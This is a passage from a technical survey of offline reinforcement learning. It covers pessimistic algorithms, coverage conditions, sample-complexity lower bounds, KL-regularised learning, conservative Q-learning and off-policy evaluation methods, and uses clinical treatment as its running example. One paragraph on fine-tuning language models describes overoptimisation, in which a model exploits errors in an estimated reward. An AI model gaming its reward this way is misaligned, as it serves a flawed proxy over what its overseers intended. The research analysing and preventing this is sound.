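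With several states and still one decision, pessimism is optimal for every C*. Its loss is of order

√( S(C*−1)/n ) + S/n

up to logarithms. For S = 1,000 and a loss of 0.01, expert data with C* = 1 require on the order of 100,000 records, while C* = 2 requires about ten million. The S/n term comes from rare states. A state that accounts for about 1/n of the cases may never appear in the data, and even an imitator cannot learn what to do there.

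Copying the most common action in each state now fails. With C* = 1.5, up to a third of the actions in the data can be wrong. If these are concentrated in a few states, they can outnumber the right action for almost half of all patients, however much data there is. The pessimistic rule also uses the rewards, so it can find the right action even when it is in the minority.

For longer sequences of decisions, Rashidinejad and colleagues prove the faster 1/n rate only when C* is within about 1/n of 1. They conjecture that VI-LCB is also optimal for intermediate values of C*, between this range and the larger values.

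### Whether pessimism is optimal

Xiao and colleagues challenge the idea that these results single out pessimism. They study a single decision among k actions, with a fixed number of records N(a) for each action a. Their rules choose the action with the highest sum of average recorded reward and α/√N(a). A negative α gives a pessimistic rule, zero a greedy one and a positive α an optimistic one. They prove that all three kinds are minimax optimal up to logarithmic factors, as long as the magnitude of α is not too large. The worst-case loss of each is of order 1/√N_min, where N_min is the smallest N(a).

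This does not contradict the failure of the greedy rule, because the two papers take the worst case over different sets of problems. Rashidinejad and colleagues consider only problems where the data cover the best action. Xiao and colleagues also include problems where the best action is the one with the fewest records. As with the untried drug in the two-worlds example, avoiding that action can lose as much reward as choosing it.

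No rule can be close to the best possible on every problem either. In a choice between two drugs, a rule that leans slightly towards one drug does very well when that drug is better. Xiao and colleagues prove that any rule must do worse than one of these rules on some problem. The ratio of its loss to the better rule's loss can grow exponentially with √(N_min), even if the comparison includes only minimax-optimal rules.

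Optimism does best when the data cover all the bad actions and miss the good ones, because the optimistic rule then picks an action that nobody has tried. Pessimism does well if just one good action has many records. Suppose five of ten actions, chosen at random, have unlimited data and the other five have one record each. Xiao and colleagues compare upper bounds on the two rules' losses and find that the pessimistic rule has the smaller bound with probability at least 99.6%. With two actions, that figure falls to 50%. Their simulations show the same pattern in the actual losses.

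The same paper also proposes a criterion that favours pessimism, which divides the loss on each problem by the difficulty of estimating the best action's value. The pessimistic rule is optimal under this criterion up to a logarithmic factor, while the greedy and optimistic rules can be worse by an arbitrarily large factor. But the criterion gives little weight to problems where the best action has few samples in the data, which are the ones where pessimism does badly.

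The case for pessimism therefore depends on who collected the data, and it is stronger for clinicians' records, which are unlikely to consist entirely of bad choices. Pessimism also guards against overestimation, regardless of coverage. When the penalties are valid, the learned policy's true return is at least as high as the learner's estimate, whereas greedy and optimistic estimates can be far too high.

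### When the objective includes risk

All these rates are for expected return. Bahrami, Mortensen and Talebi (2026), in *Provably Efficient Offline Discounted Reinforcement Learning under Recursive Entropic Risk*, replace the expectation over next states in the Bellman equation with the entropic risk measure

ρ(X) = −(1/β) ln E[e^(−βX)]

A positive β makes the objective risk-averse, a negative β makes it risk-seeking, and as β approaches zero, ρ(X) approaches the ordinary mean. Risk aversion differs from pessimism. The pessimistic penalty accounts for uncertainty due to limited data and shrinks as the data grow, whereas a risk-averse ρ puts extra weight on bad outcomes even when their probabilities are known exactly.

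Their algorithm is VI-LCB with this new update and a matching penalty. For small enough ε, they prove that any algorithm needs a number of records of at least order

S C* / ((1−γ)β²ε²) × ( e^(β/(1−γ)) + e^(−β/(1−γ)) − 2 )

where C* is the clipped coefficient. As β approaches zero, this becomes the ordinary rate with the third power. For β = 0.1, it is 1.4 times the ordinary rate at an effective horizon of 20 steps, 220 times at 100 steps and 1.2 million times at 200 steps.

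The growth is exponential because very rare outcomes can dominate ρ. With β = 0.1, a guaranteed return of 200 gives a ρ of 200. If there is a one-in-a-million chance that the return is zero instead, the mean falls by only 0.0002, but ρ falls to about 138. The learner needs on the order of a million records of the relevant action to tell these two cases apart.

The upper bound of Bahrami and colleagues has the same exponential form for small ε but is larger by a factor of 1/((1−γ)d_min). Here d_min is the optimal policy's occupancy of the state it visits least. With S states, d_min is at most 1/S, so the factor is at least 20,000 when S = 1,000 and γ = 0.95. If the optimal policy never visits some state, the upper bound is infinite.

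## Partial coverage in large state spaces

VI-LCB computes its penalties from counts, but in the septic shock records the counts are zero for almost every possible state. In a large state space, a pessimistic learner has to use the function class F instead. It keeps all the candidate functions that the records have not ruled out and chooses a policy that does well even if the least favourable of them is correct.

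### A confidence set for each policy

Xie, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Bellman-consistent Pessimism for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, apply this idea to one policy at a time. Let Π be the class of policies the learner may choose from. For a policy π, let T^π be the Bellman update that uses π's own next action instead of the best one, so that Q^π is the function T^π leaves unchanged. For every f in F, the algorithm estimates the average squared difference between f and T^πf on the data, subtracting the variance of the targets as the minimax variant of FQI does. The functions with a small enough estimate form the confidence set F_π. The threshold shrinks in proportion to 1/n, but is large enough that F_π contains Q^π with high probability. The algorithm then chooses

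π̂ = the policy in Π with the highest value of min over f in F_π of f(s₀, π)

where s₀ is the start state and f(s₀, π) is the average of f(s₀, a) over π's actions.

The minimum is a lower bound on J(π), because Q^π is one of the functions in F_π. By the same argument as for two drugs, the loss relative to any policy π is at most J(π) minus π's lower bound, however uncertain the values of the other policies are.

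Taking the minimum only at the start state avoids excessive pessimism. Suppose a treatment leads to one of two states with equal probability, and two candidates remain. One gives the states values of 1 and 0, and the other gives them 0 and 1. Ignoring discounting, both candidates give the treatment a value of 1/2, so its lower bound is 1/2. A method that takes the lowest value in each state would get 0 for both states and so 0 for the treatment, a value that neither candidate gives it.

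If the data cover the optimal policy, and Π contains it, the number of records needed is

n = O( C* ln(|F||Π|/δ) / (ε²(1−γ)²) )

with ε as a fraction of the largest possible return. This is the form of Xie and Jiang's bound for the minimax variant, with C* in place of C.

The guarantee also holds relative to policies that the data only partly cover. Xie and colleagues split the occupancy of such a policy into a well-covered part and a remainder. The remainder adds to the loss only if functions in the policy's confidence set disagree there. The bound holds for every split, including the best one, so the learner does not have to choose where to split.

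In return, F has to satisfy a stronger assumption. It must contain Q^π for every policy π in Π, and applying T^π to any function in F must give another function in F. A policy's value function depends on everything the policy does later, so for a thousand rules for starting vasopressin, F may have to contain a thousand value functions, including those of rules no doctor would use.

Searching over all policies and confidence sets is also impractical. Xie and colleagues therefore give a second version that replaces the confidence set with a penalty on Bellman errors and improves the policy step by step. This version can run on real data but has a weaker guarantee.

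### Classes that contain only the optimal value function

F would be easier to choose if it had to contain only Q*, but the lower bound of Foster and colleagues shows that this condition is not enough by itself, even with full coverage. Two papers from 2022 add a class W of weight functions that contains the optimal policy's density ratio, and each makes one further change to the problem.

Zhan, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Realizability and Single-policy Concentrability*, use a linear program that searches for an occupancy measure d instead of a policy. It maximises the average reward under d, subject to a flow condition. The share of time spent in each state must equal the share from episodes that start there plus the share from transitions that lead there:

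d(s) = (1−γ)ρ(s) + γ × the sum over s′ and a′ of P(s | s′, a′) d(s′, a′)

where ρ is the distribution of start states. The algorithm attaches a multiplier v(s) to each of these conditions and writes d as w × μ. It then looks for the w in W that maximises, and the v in a class V that minimises,

(1−γ) E_ρ[v(s)] + E_μ[ w(s, a)(r + γv(s′) − v(s)) ] − α E_μ[h(w(s, a))]

Without the last term, the solution is V* and the density ratio of an optimal policy. The errors are not squared, so the double-sampling problem does not arise. The last term uses a strongly convex function h, such as the square, to penalise occupancies that differ greatly from the data.

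Zhan and colleagues show with a small example why the penalty matters. In state A, one action leads to state B, which gives a reward of 1. The other leads to state C, where one of two actions gives 1 and the other gives 0. Both actions in A are optimal, and V* is 1 in all three states. The data contain both actions in A but nothing from C. Suppose W contains the correct density ratio for going to B and a false one that combines the action leading to C with later visits to B. Because B and C have the same value, the objective without the penalty is equal for the two ratios, even with unlimited data. A learner that picks the false ratio goes to C, where it has no data for choosing between the two actions.

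The penalty gives the problem a single best w, and any w with a nearly optimal objective value must be close to it. However, V and W must now contain the solution of the penalised problem, and α must shrink with ε for the learned policy to compete with the ordinary optimal policy. According to Chen and Jiang (2022), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning Under Value and Density-Ratio Realizability*, the number of samples then grows as 1/ε⁶, so halving ε requires 64 times as much data. They also say the method has an advantage over their own when the data do not cover the optimal policy, because it is still guaranteed to compete with the best policy that the data do cover.

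The same linear program leads to a fast algorithm for linear MDPs. In *Offline Primal-Dual Reinforcement Learning for Linear MDPs*, Gabbianelli, Okolo and colleagues (2023) show that the algorithm needs on the order of 1/ε⁴ samples under partial coverage and that its computing time grows linearly with the number of samples, n. They report that the practical version of Bellman-consistent pessimism needs on the order of 1/ε⁵ samples.

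Chen and Jiang leave the objective unchanged and instead assume a value gap. The gap Δ is the smallest difference, over all states, between the value of the best action and that of the second-best action under Q*. Their algorithm discards every function in F that has a gap below Δ or a large average Bellman error under some weight function in W. From the rest, it picks the function with the lowest value at the start state and outputs the policy that takes the highest-valued action under that function.

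Without the gap, this procedure can estimate J(π*) accurately and still output a bad policy. In their example, going left at the start leads to a reward of 1, going right leads to no reward, and the data contain only the left path. A false candidate matches Q* except that it also assigns a value of 1 to going right. It passes every test and has the correct start value, but its values for the two first actions are tied, so its policy may go right.

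With a gap, let f be the chosen function, and consider an episode of H steps under π*. Each time the learned policy π_f would choose differently from π*, f gives the action of π* a value at least Δ below its own maximum. Adding up these differences along the episode gives

f(s₀) ≥ J(π*) − He + Δ × (expected number of disagreements)

where f(s₀) is the highest value f gives to any first action and e bounds the average Bellman error at each step. Q* also passes the tests, and f has the lowest start value of all the functions that do, so f(s₀) is at most J(π*). The expected number of disagreements is therefore at most He/Δ. Each can cost at most H, so the loss is at most H²e/Δ.

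The resulting sample bound grows as 1/(ε²Δ²). It is H²/Δ² times the bound for estimating J(π*) alone, or 10,000 times when H = 10 and Δ = 0.1. The gap assumption is also hard to satisfy in medicine, because it requires that for every possible patient, starting vasopressin now is clearly better or clearly worse than waiting. Chen and Jiang show that a few states without a gap do little harm if no function in W gives them much weight.

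### Why completeness does not help enough

Bellman completeness removes the need for a class of density ratios under full coverage, but not under partial coverage. Liu, Snyder and Wei prove the latter in *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q∗-Approximation and Partial Coverage*, using a class of only four functions.

Their process starts with a choice between actions u and v. One gives a reward of 1 with probability 1/2 and leads to a random state in group A. The other gives a reward of 1 with probability 1/2+Δ and leads to a random state in group B. Each group has m states, and the learner doesn't know which action leads to which group or which states are in each group. Every state in group A leads to an end state s_A, and those in group B lead to s_B. The learner then chooses among three actions, x, y and z, whose rewards depend on which of two worlds the learner is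 in.

| Last action | s_A, world 1 | s_A, world 2 | s_B, world 1 | s_B, world 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 1 | −2 | 0 | −2 |
| y | −2 | 1 | −2 | 0 |
| z | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The optimal policy goes to group B and then takes z, for an expected return of 3/2+Δ. The data contain u and v equally often, all the middle states equally often, and both end states equally often, but only with action z. The optimal policy visits half of these state-action pairs, each twice as often as it appears in the data, so C* is 2.

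The best last action gives a reward of 1 in both end states, so every middle state has the value 1 under Q*, whichever group it belongs to. Q* is uncertain only in which first action is better by Δ and whether x or y gives the reward in s_A, so there are four possible functions, and F contains them all. F is also complete, because the Bellman update of either version of the end-state values is 1 in every middle state, and the update of those values gives one of the two possible versions of the first step.

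The learner cannot tell x from y using the data. Guessing between them in s_A gives an average reward of −1/2, so the learner does better to take z, which gives 0. The state s_A is therefore worth 0 to a learner restricted to the data, although its value under Q* is 1. Choosing the wrong first action lowers the return by 1+Δ, even though the two actions differ by only Δ under Q*.

A learner can know Q* almost exactly and still not know which policy is safe. Q*(s, a) is the expected return from taking a in s and then acting optimally, but after a bad first choice, the learner does not know what the optimal actions are.

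The learner could find the right first action from the rewards, but distinguishing 1/2 from 1/2+Δ takes on the order of 1/Δ² records. Otherwise, it needs the same middle state in two records, one showing which action led there and one showing which end state came next. As in the construction of Foster and colleagues, such matches are rare until n is around √S. With n records of each step, Liu, Snyder and Wei prove that the expected loss is at least

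½ (1 − 6n²/m − 4√n Δ)

provided that m is at least 4n². For 10¹⁴ states and Δ = 0.0001, an expected loss below 1/4 takes at least about 390,000 records of each step.

To get a bound for smaller losses, they add a new start state that leads to this process with probability 4ε and otherwise to a sequence of steps without rewards. An overall loss of ε then corresponds to a loss of 1/4 in the hard part, but only a fraction 4ε of the data comes from there. The number of samples needed is at least on the order of

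(1/ε) × min{ √S, 1/Δ² }

In a choice between two drugs, the loss from failing to detect a difference of Δ is at most Δ, so small differences don't matter. Small differences matter a great deal here, and the bound can be arbitrarily large for a fixed ε if S is large and Δ is small.

A learner given whole trajectories could solve the original problem, because it could see which end state follows each first action. Liu, Snyder and Wei restore the difficulty by repeating the middle steps and adding an action that moves the patient to a random member of either group. The optimal policy avoids this added action because its reward is −2, but in most recorded trajectories it breaks the link between the first action and the end state. The bound then gains a 2^H term inside the minimum and shrinks by a factor polynomial in H.

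This case does not contradict the positive results, because it violates their assumptions. Under the policy that always ends with z, states in group A have the value 0 and states in group B have the value 1. Bellman-consistent pessimism requires F to contain the value functions of all policies, so F would need a different function for every possible grouping, and ln|F| would grow in proportion to the number of states. The optimal policy's density ratio also depends on the grouping, since it is zero on group A.

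The lower bound also does not apply to linear classes. According to Liu, Snyder and Wei, Golowich and Moitra showed in 2024 that a complete linear class containing Q* is enough under partial coverage. A linear class would also contain the average of the two versions of the end-state values. The maximum of this average is 0 in s_A and 1 in s_B, so its Bellman update differs between the groups and is not a linear combination of the four functions.

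### Two ways of being pessimistic

Xie and colleagues use policy-centric pessimism, which finds the worst case for each policy and picks the policy with the best worst case. Methods that assume only that the function class contains Q* often use value-centric pessimism instead. It finds the candidate function with the lowest optimal value and follows that function's best actions, as in the gap-based algorithm of Chen and Jiang.

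Liu, Snyder and Wei compare the two in a single decision with two actions and two remaining candidates. Let Δ be at most 0.01.

| | Value of x | Value of y | Best value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Candidate 2 | 1/2 − Δ | 1/2 + Δ | 1/2 + Δ |
| Worst case | 1/2 − Δ | 0 | |

Policy-centric pessimism chooses x because x has the better worst case. Value-centric pessimism selects candidate 2 because that candidate has the lower best value, and therefore chooses y. Choosing y loses 1 if candidate 1 is correct, while choosing x loses only 2Δ, or at most 0.02, if candidate 2 is correct.

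The policy-centric choice is safer, but over several steps it requires the value of a fixed policy under each candidate. A function in a class for Q* gives only the value of acting optimally after the first step. In the four-function construction, for example, no candidate gives the value of always ending with z. Earlier methods for such classes therefore used value-centric pessimism.

### Decision complexity and estimation error

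To get around this, Liu, Snyder and Wei consider every model of the decision process whose optimal value function is in the confidence set. The learner chooses a probability distribution over policies, and an imaginary opponent chooses one of these models to make the learner's loss as large as possible. The opponent also pays a penalty, equal to η times the largest squared average Bellman error of any remaining candidate along the optimal path of the chosen model. The learner picks the distribution with the lowest worst case after this penalty, and they prove that

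J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ decision complexity + η × estimation error

where J(π̂) is the average return under the chosen distribution.

The estimation error is the largest squared average Bellman error that any remaining candidate has along the true optimal path. Data that cover π* can reduce it to the order of C*/n. The decision complexity is the worst case that the learner achieves against the opponent, and it measures how much loss the remaining uncertainty can cause. In the four-function construction, the estimation error is at most Δ², so nearly all the loss comes from the decision complexity.

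The penalty uses each model's optimal path because an offline learner cannot test a model by following that model's optimal policy and collecting new data. It gives less weight to models whose optimal policies depend on situations the data covers poorly.

The new rule can choose an action that is not the best under any candidate. Suppose one candidate gives actions x, y and z the values 1, 0 and 1−Δ, and another gives them 0, 1 and 1−Δ. Value-centric pessimism picks x or y and may lose 1, while the new rule picks z and loses only Δ. But the new rule has to optimise over every model consistent with the confidence set, so it is a result about how much data is enough rather than a practical algorithm.

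Three conditions keep the decision complexity small. One is a value gap Δ, under which the complexity is at most H²/(2ηΔ²) plus η times the estimation error. With the best choice of η, the loss is of order H/Δ times the square root of the estimation error, so the number of samples needed grows as 1/(ε²Δ²). The lower bound implies that the dependence on Δ is unavoidable in large state spaces. The rule can be applied without knowing Δ, whereas Chen and Jiang's algorithm requires either the value of Δ or some online experiments.

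A gap is impossible when the action is a continuous dose, because a slightly different dose has almost the same value. The second condition requires the value to fall fast enough with distance from the best action, for example in proportion to the square of that distance. It applies when Q* is linear in known features and similar actions have similar values under every policy. A dose-response curve with a rounded peak could satisfy this condition, but one with a flat top could not. The third condition is regularisation towards a reference policy.

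Each of these can be combined with any of three conditions on the estimation error: Bellman completeness, a class W that contains the optimal policy's density ratio, or low Bellman rank. Low Bellman rank means that the average Bellman error of a function under a policy is the inner product of two short vectors, one for the policy and one for the function. Online learners can exploit this structure with ordinary data, but Liu, Snyder and Wei show that offline learners need pairs of independent records from the same randomly drawn policy. The product of the errors on the two records is then an unbiased estimate of the squared average error. A hospital could provide such pairs if it recorded which clinician treated each patient and each clinician followed a fixed policy. The vectors of the policies that generated the data must also cover the optimal policy's vector. If either requirement fails,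 the number of samples needed can grow exponentially with the horizon.

Earlier work had covered two of these nine combinations. Chen and Jiang combined a gap with density ratios, and in 2023 Uehara and colleagues combined regularisation with density ratios.

### Staying close to a reference policy

Regularised learning changes the objective. At every step, the learner pays α times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between its action probabilities and those of a reference policy π_ref. The optimal policy is then

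π*(a | s) ∝ π_ref(a | s) exp(Q*(s, a)/α)

where Q* includes the future penalties. A small change in Q* now changes the action probabilities only slightly, whereas without the penalty it can switch the policy from one action to another.

This also removes the four-function counterexample. If the reference policy sometimes takes x or y in the end states, so does the regularised optimum, and the data no longer cover it. If the reference policy always takes z there, the two groups have the values 0 and 1, and F must contain a function for every grouping.

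With regularisation, the loss grows with the square of the difference between the learned policy and the optimal one. Liu, Snyder and Wei use this to prove that on the order of C*/ε² samples are enough, where Uehara and colleagues needed 1/ε⁴. The constants are large. For H = 10 and α = 1, their bound on the loss is about 123,000 times the square root of the estimation error. The faster rate also applies only to the regularised objective, and when they measure the loss in ordinary return, their sample bound is again on the order of 1/ε⁴.

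For finite tables, regularised learning can be faster still. Andrew Liu (2026), in *Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions*, proves that for small ε and a coverage coefficient of at least 4, the number of samples needed can be at least on the order of

K C* / ( (1−γ)³ ε max{ε, α} )

where K is the number of state-action pairs. When ε is smaller than α, the bound grows as 1/(αε) instead of 1/ε². For α = 10 and ε = 0.1, this is a hundred times less. On the other hand, K replaces the number of states S in the ordinary rate, because the regularised optimum gives every action some probability and the data must therefore cover all of them.

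A pessimistic version of value iteration reaches this rate, up to logarithmic factors, when α is at least 1.4/(1−γ). Since no return exceeds 1/(1−γ), the formula for π* implies that, for such α, no action is more than about twice as likely under π* as under the reference policy. Andrew Liu therefore proves the fast rate for policies that differ only moderately from the reference policy. For smaller α, the general upper bound is larger by a factor of about 1/(1−γ), but this factor disappears once every relevant pair has enough records.

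Language models are also usually fine-tuned with KL regularisation, often on a fixed set of preferences between pairs of answers. The reference policy is the model before fine-tuning. Each state is the text so far, so transitions are deterministic, and an answer can be at most e^(R/α) times as likely under the regularised optimum as under the reference model, where R is the largest possible return. This factor is about 2.7 for α = R but 22,000 for α = R/10. Andrew Liu reports that Huang and colleagues argued in 2024 that the KL penalty does not prevent overoptimisation, in which a model exploits errors in the estimated reward, when the data cover only a single good policy. They replace it with a penalty based on the χ² divergence, which grows with the ratio between new and old probabilities rather than with its logarithm. If fine-tuning raises an answer's probability from one in a million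 to one in ten, that answer adds about 1.2 to the KL divergence but 10,000 to the χ² divergence. Wu and colleagues showed in 2025 that learning from preferences can succeed without pessimism under a KL penalty, but their bound contains a factor exponential in the reward range divided by α. For preference data in general offline reinforcement learning, *OPRIDE* (2026) builds on Bellman-consistent pessimism instead.

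### Conservative Q-learning

Conservative Q-learning (CQL), which Kumar and colleagues introduced in 2020, is one of the most widely used offline algorithms. It needs neither counts nor a confidence set. In the form that Liu, Snyder and Wei analyse, it chooses the f in F that minimises

E_D[f(s) − f(s, a)] + λ E_D[(f(s, a) − (T̂f)(s, a))²]

Here E_D is the average over the dataset, f(s) is the value of acting optimally in state s according to f, and T̂f is the function in a second class G that best fits the Bellman targets. The first term measures how much better the optimal action looks than the recorded one, and the second penalises Bellman errors.

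Suppose a hospital has only used drug A, with an average reward of 0.9. The Bellman term keeps f close to 0.9 for A but does not restrict the value of drug B. The first term is 0.1 if f gives B a value of 1, and zero if f gives B any value up to 0.9. CQL therefore does not favor the untried drug.

Over several steps, the first term lowers the value at the start state. If f satisfies the Bellman equation on the data, then adding up its values along the recorded trajectories gives

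f(s₀) = J(π_b) + the expected sum over all steps of f(s) − f(s, a)

where π_b is the behaviour policy. J(π_b) does not depend on f, so minimising the first term of the CQL objective is the same as choosing the candidate with the lowest start value. CQL is thus a form of value-centric pessimism.

Earlier sample guarantees for CQL covered only finite tables. Liu, Snyder and Wei prove the first one for general function classes. They assume that F contains Q*, that G contains the Bellman update of every function in F, that the data come from an actual policy, and that the objective includes a KL penalty with weight α. The loss is then at most of order

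(H⁴/α²) × ( λH² ln(|F||G|/δ)/n + H C*/λ )

A small λ allows large Bellman errors (the second term in the brackets), while a large λ makes the algorithm more sensitive to errors in T̂f. The best λ grows as √n, and the algorithm then needs on the order of H¹¹C* ln(|F||G|/δ)/(α⁴ε²) samples. For H = 10, the factor H¹¹ alone is 100 billion. Without the KL penalty or some other condition on the decision complexity, no such guarantee is possible, because the four-function construction satisfies all the other assumptions.

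## Estimating a policy's value from another policy's data

An algorithm such as CQL outputs a policy π, but a hospital needs to know how good π is before anyone follows it. Off-policy evaluation (OPE) estimates the policy's return J(π), or its cost J_c(π) if c replaces the reward. This is easier than finding the best policy, because only π's own actions have to appear in the data. But the data come from the behaviour policy π_b, so the estimate has to correct for the difference between the two policies.

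### Reweighting whole trajectories

Importance sampling makes the correction by giving more weight to trajectories that π would be likely to produce. The probability of a trajectory is the probability of its start state times the probabilities of all its actions and transitions. Only the action probabilities depend on the policy. If we divide the trajectory's probability under π by its probability under π_b, the unknown start and transition probabilities therefore cancel, which leaves the weight

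ρ = the product over all steps t of π(a_t | s_t) / π_b(a_t | s_t)

The estimate of J(π) is the average of ρ times the recorded return. It is unbiased, meaning that its expected value over possible datasets is J(π). It requires the action probabilities of π_b, which must be above zero for every action π might take, but no function class or model of the transitions.

The drawback of this estimator is its high variance. Suppose the behaviour policy chose evenly between two actions at each of 20 steps, and π always takes one particular action in each state. Each action that matches π's choice doubles the trajectory's weight, and any mismatch makes the weight zero. A trajectory matches π at every step with probability 1/2²⁰, about one in a million, and its weight is then 1,048,576. About 99% of datasets of 10,000 trajectories contain no match, so their estimate is zero. If a dataset contains one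 match, the estimate is about 105 times that trajectory's return. The errors cancel on average across datasets, but the estimate from any single dataset is unusable.

The variance depends on the average squared weight, which in this example doubles at each step. If π instead took one action 60% of the time and the other 40%, the factor per step would be 0.6²/0.5 + 0.4²/0.5 = 1.04. The average squared weight would be only 2.2 after 20 steps, but 111 after 120 steps. Importance sampling is therefore most useful when the horizon is short or π is close to the policy that collected the data.

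Weighted importance sampling divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of trajectories. The estimate is then a weighted average of the recorded returns, so it cannot fall outside their range. Dividing by the weights lowers the variance but introduces a bias, which disappears as the dataset grows. If exactly one trajectory matches π, the estimate is that trajectory's return, and if none does, the estimate is undefined.

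Another improvement is to weight each reward by only the ratios up to its own step. This adds no bias, because an action at step 10 cannot change the reward at step 3. *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang and Li, 2015) describes this step-wise version, which other papers call per-decision importance sampling. Among the 10,000 trajectories above, about 312 match π for the first five steps and about one matches for the first 13, so early rewards are fairly easy to estimate but late ones are not. If the only reward is survival at the end, per-decision weights do not help.

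### Adding a value function

The doubly robust estimator starts from a predicted reward and uses the weights only to correct the prediction's errors. Suppose there is a single decision, clinicians choose evenly between two drugs, and π always gives drug B, which has a reward of 0.8. With importance sampling, each patient contributes either 0 or 1.6, with a mean of 0.8 and a variance of 0.64. Suppose a regression on separate data predicts 0.7 for drug B. The doubly robust estimator starts with 0.7 for every patient and adds 2 × (0.8 − 0.7) for those who received B. Each patient then contributes either 0.7 or 0.9, so the mean is still 0.8 but the variance falls to 0.01.

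For a sequence of decisions, Jiang and Li apply the same correction backwards from the last step:

estimate from step t = V̂(s_t) + ρ_t × (r_t + γ × estimate from step t+1 − Q̂(s_t, a_t))

Here ρ_t is the ratio for step t alone, Q̂ is the fitted action value, and V̂ is its average over π's actions. If Q̂ is zero everywhere, the estimator is per-decision importance sampling. When π_b is known, the estimator is unbiased for any Q̂ that comes from separate data, though a very poor Q̂ can increase the variance. For example, predicting 2 for drug B gives contributions of 2 and −0.4, whose variance is 1.44.

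The doubly robust estimator gets its name from the case where π_b is unknown. The analyst then has to estimate both the action probabilities and the value function, and with enough data the result is correct if either model is correct.

Jiang and Li test the doubly robust estimator on Mountain Car, a standard simulation in which a car must climb a hill. They use 5,000 trajectories of 100 steps, with actions chosen at random, and four target policies at different distances from random behaviour. The estimator has the smallest error of the weighting methods for all four, even though they set aside part of the data to fit Q̂. In a sailing simulation, weighted importance sampling does as well for two of the four policies.

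### What no unbiased estimator can avoid

Even a perfect Q̂ leaves some variance, because it cannot predict chance events. Jiang and Li prove that this remainder is unavoidable if the analyst assumes nothing about how the state summarises the past. They treat the whole history as the state, with one reward at the end and no discounting. The variance of any unbiased estimator, per trajectory, is then at least

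the sum over t of E[ (ρ₀ × … × ρ_{t−1})² × Var(V^π(s_t) | everything before s_t) ]

Each term measures the effect of chance at one step on the expected return, multiplied by the squared weight so far. The doubly robust estimator with a perfect Q̂ reaches this bound.

In the 20-step example, suppose a patient who follows π survives with probability 1/2, and chance decides the outcome only after the last action. The variance of this outcome is 0.25 and the average squared weight is 2²⁰, so the bound is 262,144. With 10,000 trajectories, every unbiased estimate of the survival rate has a standard deviation of at least 5.1, although the rate must lie between 0 and 1. Reducing this minimum to 0.1 takes about 26 million trajectories.

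A better estimate therefore requires either stronger assumptions or some bias. Jiang and Li are reluctant to add assumptions at this stage, because each one makes the estimate less credible. They try a variant that also subtracts the predicted value of the next state, using a model of the transitions. Its bias is at most proportional to the model's error. The variant performs best on simulated fundraising emails with 22 steps and 12 actions, but there the model has almost the same form as the simulator.

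### Weights on states

Liu, Tang and colleagues (2018), in *Breaking the Curse of Horizon*, weight states instead of trajectories. Each record gets the weight

w_π(s, a) = [d^π(s) / d^{π_b}(s)] × [π(a | s) / π_b(a | s)]

where d(s) is the share of time a policy spends in state s. This is the density ratio from the discussion of coverage, and it contains only one action ratio. If all the action sequences in the 20-step example pass through a single state, w_π is 2 for records with the matching action and 0 for the rest. Half of the 200,000 records then contribute, where previously there was usually no matching trajectory at all.

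The state ratio is unknown, so the analyst has to estimate it. The correct weights make the records satisfy the flow condition that Zhan and colleagues use in their linear program. Liu and colleagues choose weights that minimise the largest violation of this condition over a class of test functions. They give a formula for this maximum for some classes.

The lower variance depends on the Markov assumption, since the method treats all visits to a state as interchangeable. If a state leaves out something important about the patient's past, the estimate can be biased. But if the state is the entire history, the state ratio is the product of all the earlier action ratios, and the variance is exponential again. Bias also arises if the class of weights does not contain the true ratio. *Doubly Robust Bias Reduction in Infinite Horizon Off-Policy Estimation* (2019) adds a fitted value function, so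 the estimate can be accurate if either the state ratio or the value function is.

### Fitted Q-evaluation

Fitted Q-evaluation (FQE) estimates a policy's value without importance weights. *Batch Policy Learning under Constraints* (Le, Voloshin and Yue, 2019) introduces it to check whether a learned policy respects its cost limits. FQE runs fitted Q-iteration for a fixed policy π and a cost c, but uses π's next action in the target instead of the best one. The target for each record is c + γQ_{k−1}(s′, π(s′)), where Q_{k−1} is the function fitted in the previous round. After K rounds, the estimate of J_c(π) is the average of Q_K(s, π(s)) over the start states.

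FQE does not need π_b's action probabilities, which a hospital rarely knows. It has low variance because every record contributes to the regression. But it is biased whenever F cannot represent the Bellman updates for π, and it can diverge for the same reasons as FQI.

Le and colleagues bound the error. Let c_max be the largest cost per step and b the largest distance between the Bellman update of a function in F and its best approximation in F. With probability at least 1−δ,

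|estimate − J_c(π)| ≤ √γ/(1−γ)^{3/2} × [ √C (2b + ε) + 2γ^{K/2} c_max/√(1−γ) ]

when the number of records is of order

n = (c_max⁴/ε²) × ( ln(K/δ) + D ln(c_max²/ε²) + ln D )

D measures the complexity of F and takes the place of ln|F|. C averages the stepwise density ratios over future steps and allows the policy to change at every step, so it requires more coverage than π alone would.

With γ = 0.9, C = 10 and c_max = 1, J_c(π) is at most 10. About 145 rounds bring the last term below 0.1. But if F misses an update by 0.01, the bound allows an error of 1.9, however much data there is. Keeping the sampling error below 0.5 with D = 100 takes about 40 million records, ignoring constant factors. The actual error may be much smaller, but the bound is too loose to certify that a policy meets its cost limit.

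In practice FQE often does much better. Le and colleagues compare it with per-decision importance sampling and with the standard and weighted doubly robust estimators. In each of two simulations, they estimate one policy's cost from random subsets of 10% to 100% of the data, with 30 trials per subset size. In the first, an 8 × 8 grid of ice with holes and 5,000 recorded trajectories, FQE performs about as well as the two doubly robust methods. In the second, a car-racing game with images as states and about 94,000 recorded transitions, FQE is clearly the most accurate. This evidence is limited because it covers only two policies and comes from the method's inventors.

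### Larger comparisons

Voloshin, Le and colleagues (2019), in *Empirical Study of Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, compare 33 methods in eight environments, with horizons from 2 to 1,000 steps. The study is not fully independent, because all three inventors of FQE are among its four authors. It repeats each experiment ten times and counts how often a method comes within 10% of the best one. Its recommended methods have these scores:

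| Method | How it works | Near the best |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC with FQE | Mixes doubly robust estimates with FQE | 30.0% |
| FQE | Repeated regression | 23.7% |
| IH | Weights on states | 19.0% |
| MAGIC with Q(λ) | Mixes doubly robust estimates with Q(λ) | 17.3% |
| Q(λ) | Repeated regression over several steps | 15.0% |
| Weighted per-decision importance sampling | Weights on trajectories | 4.7% |

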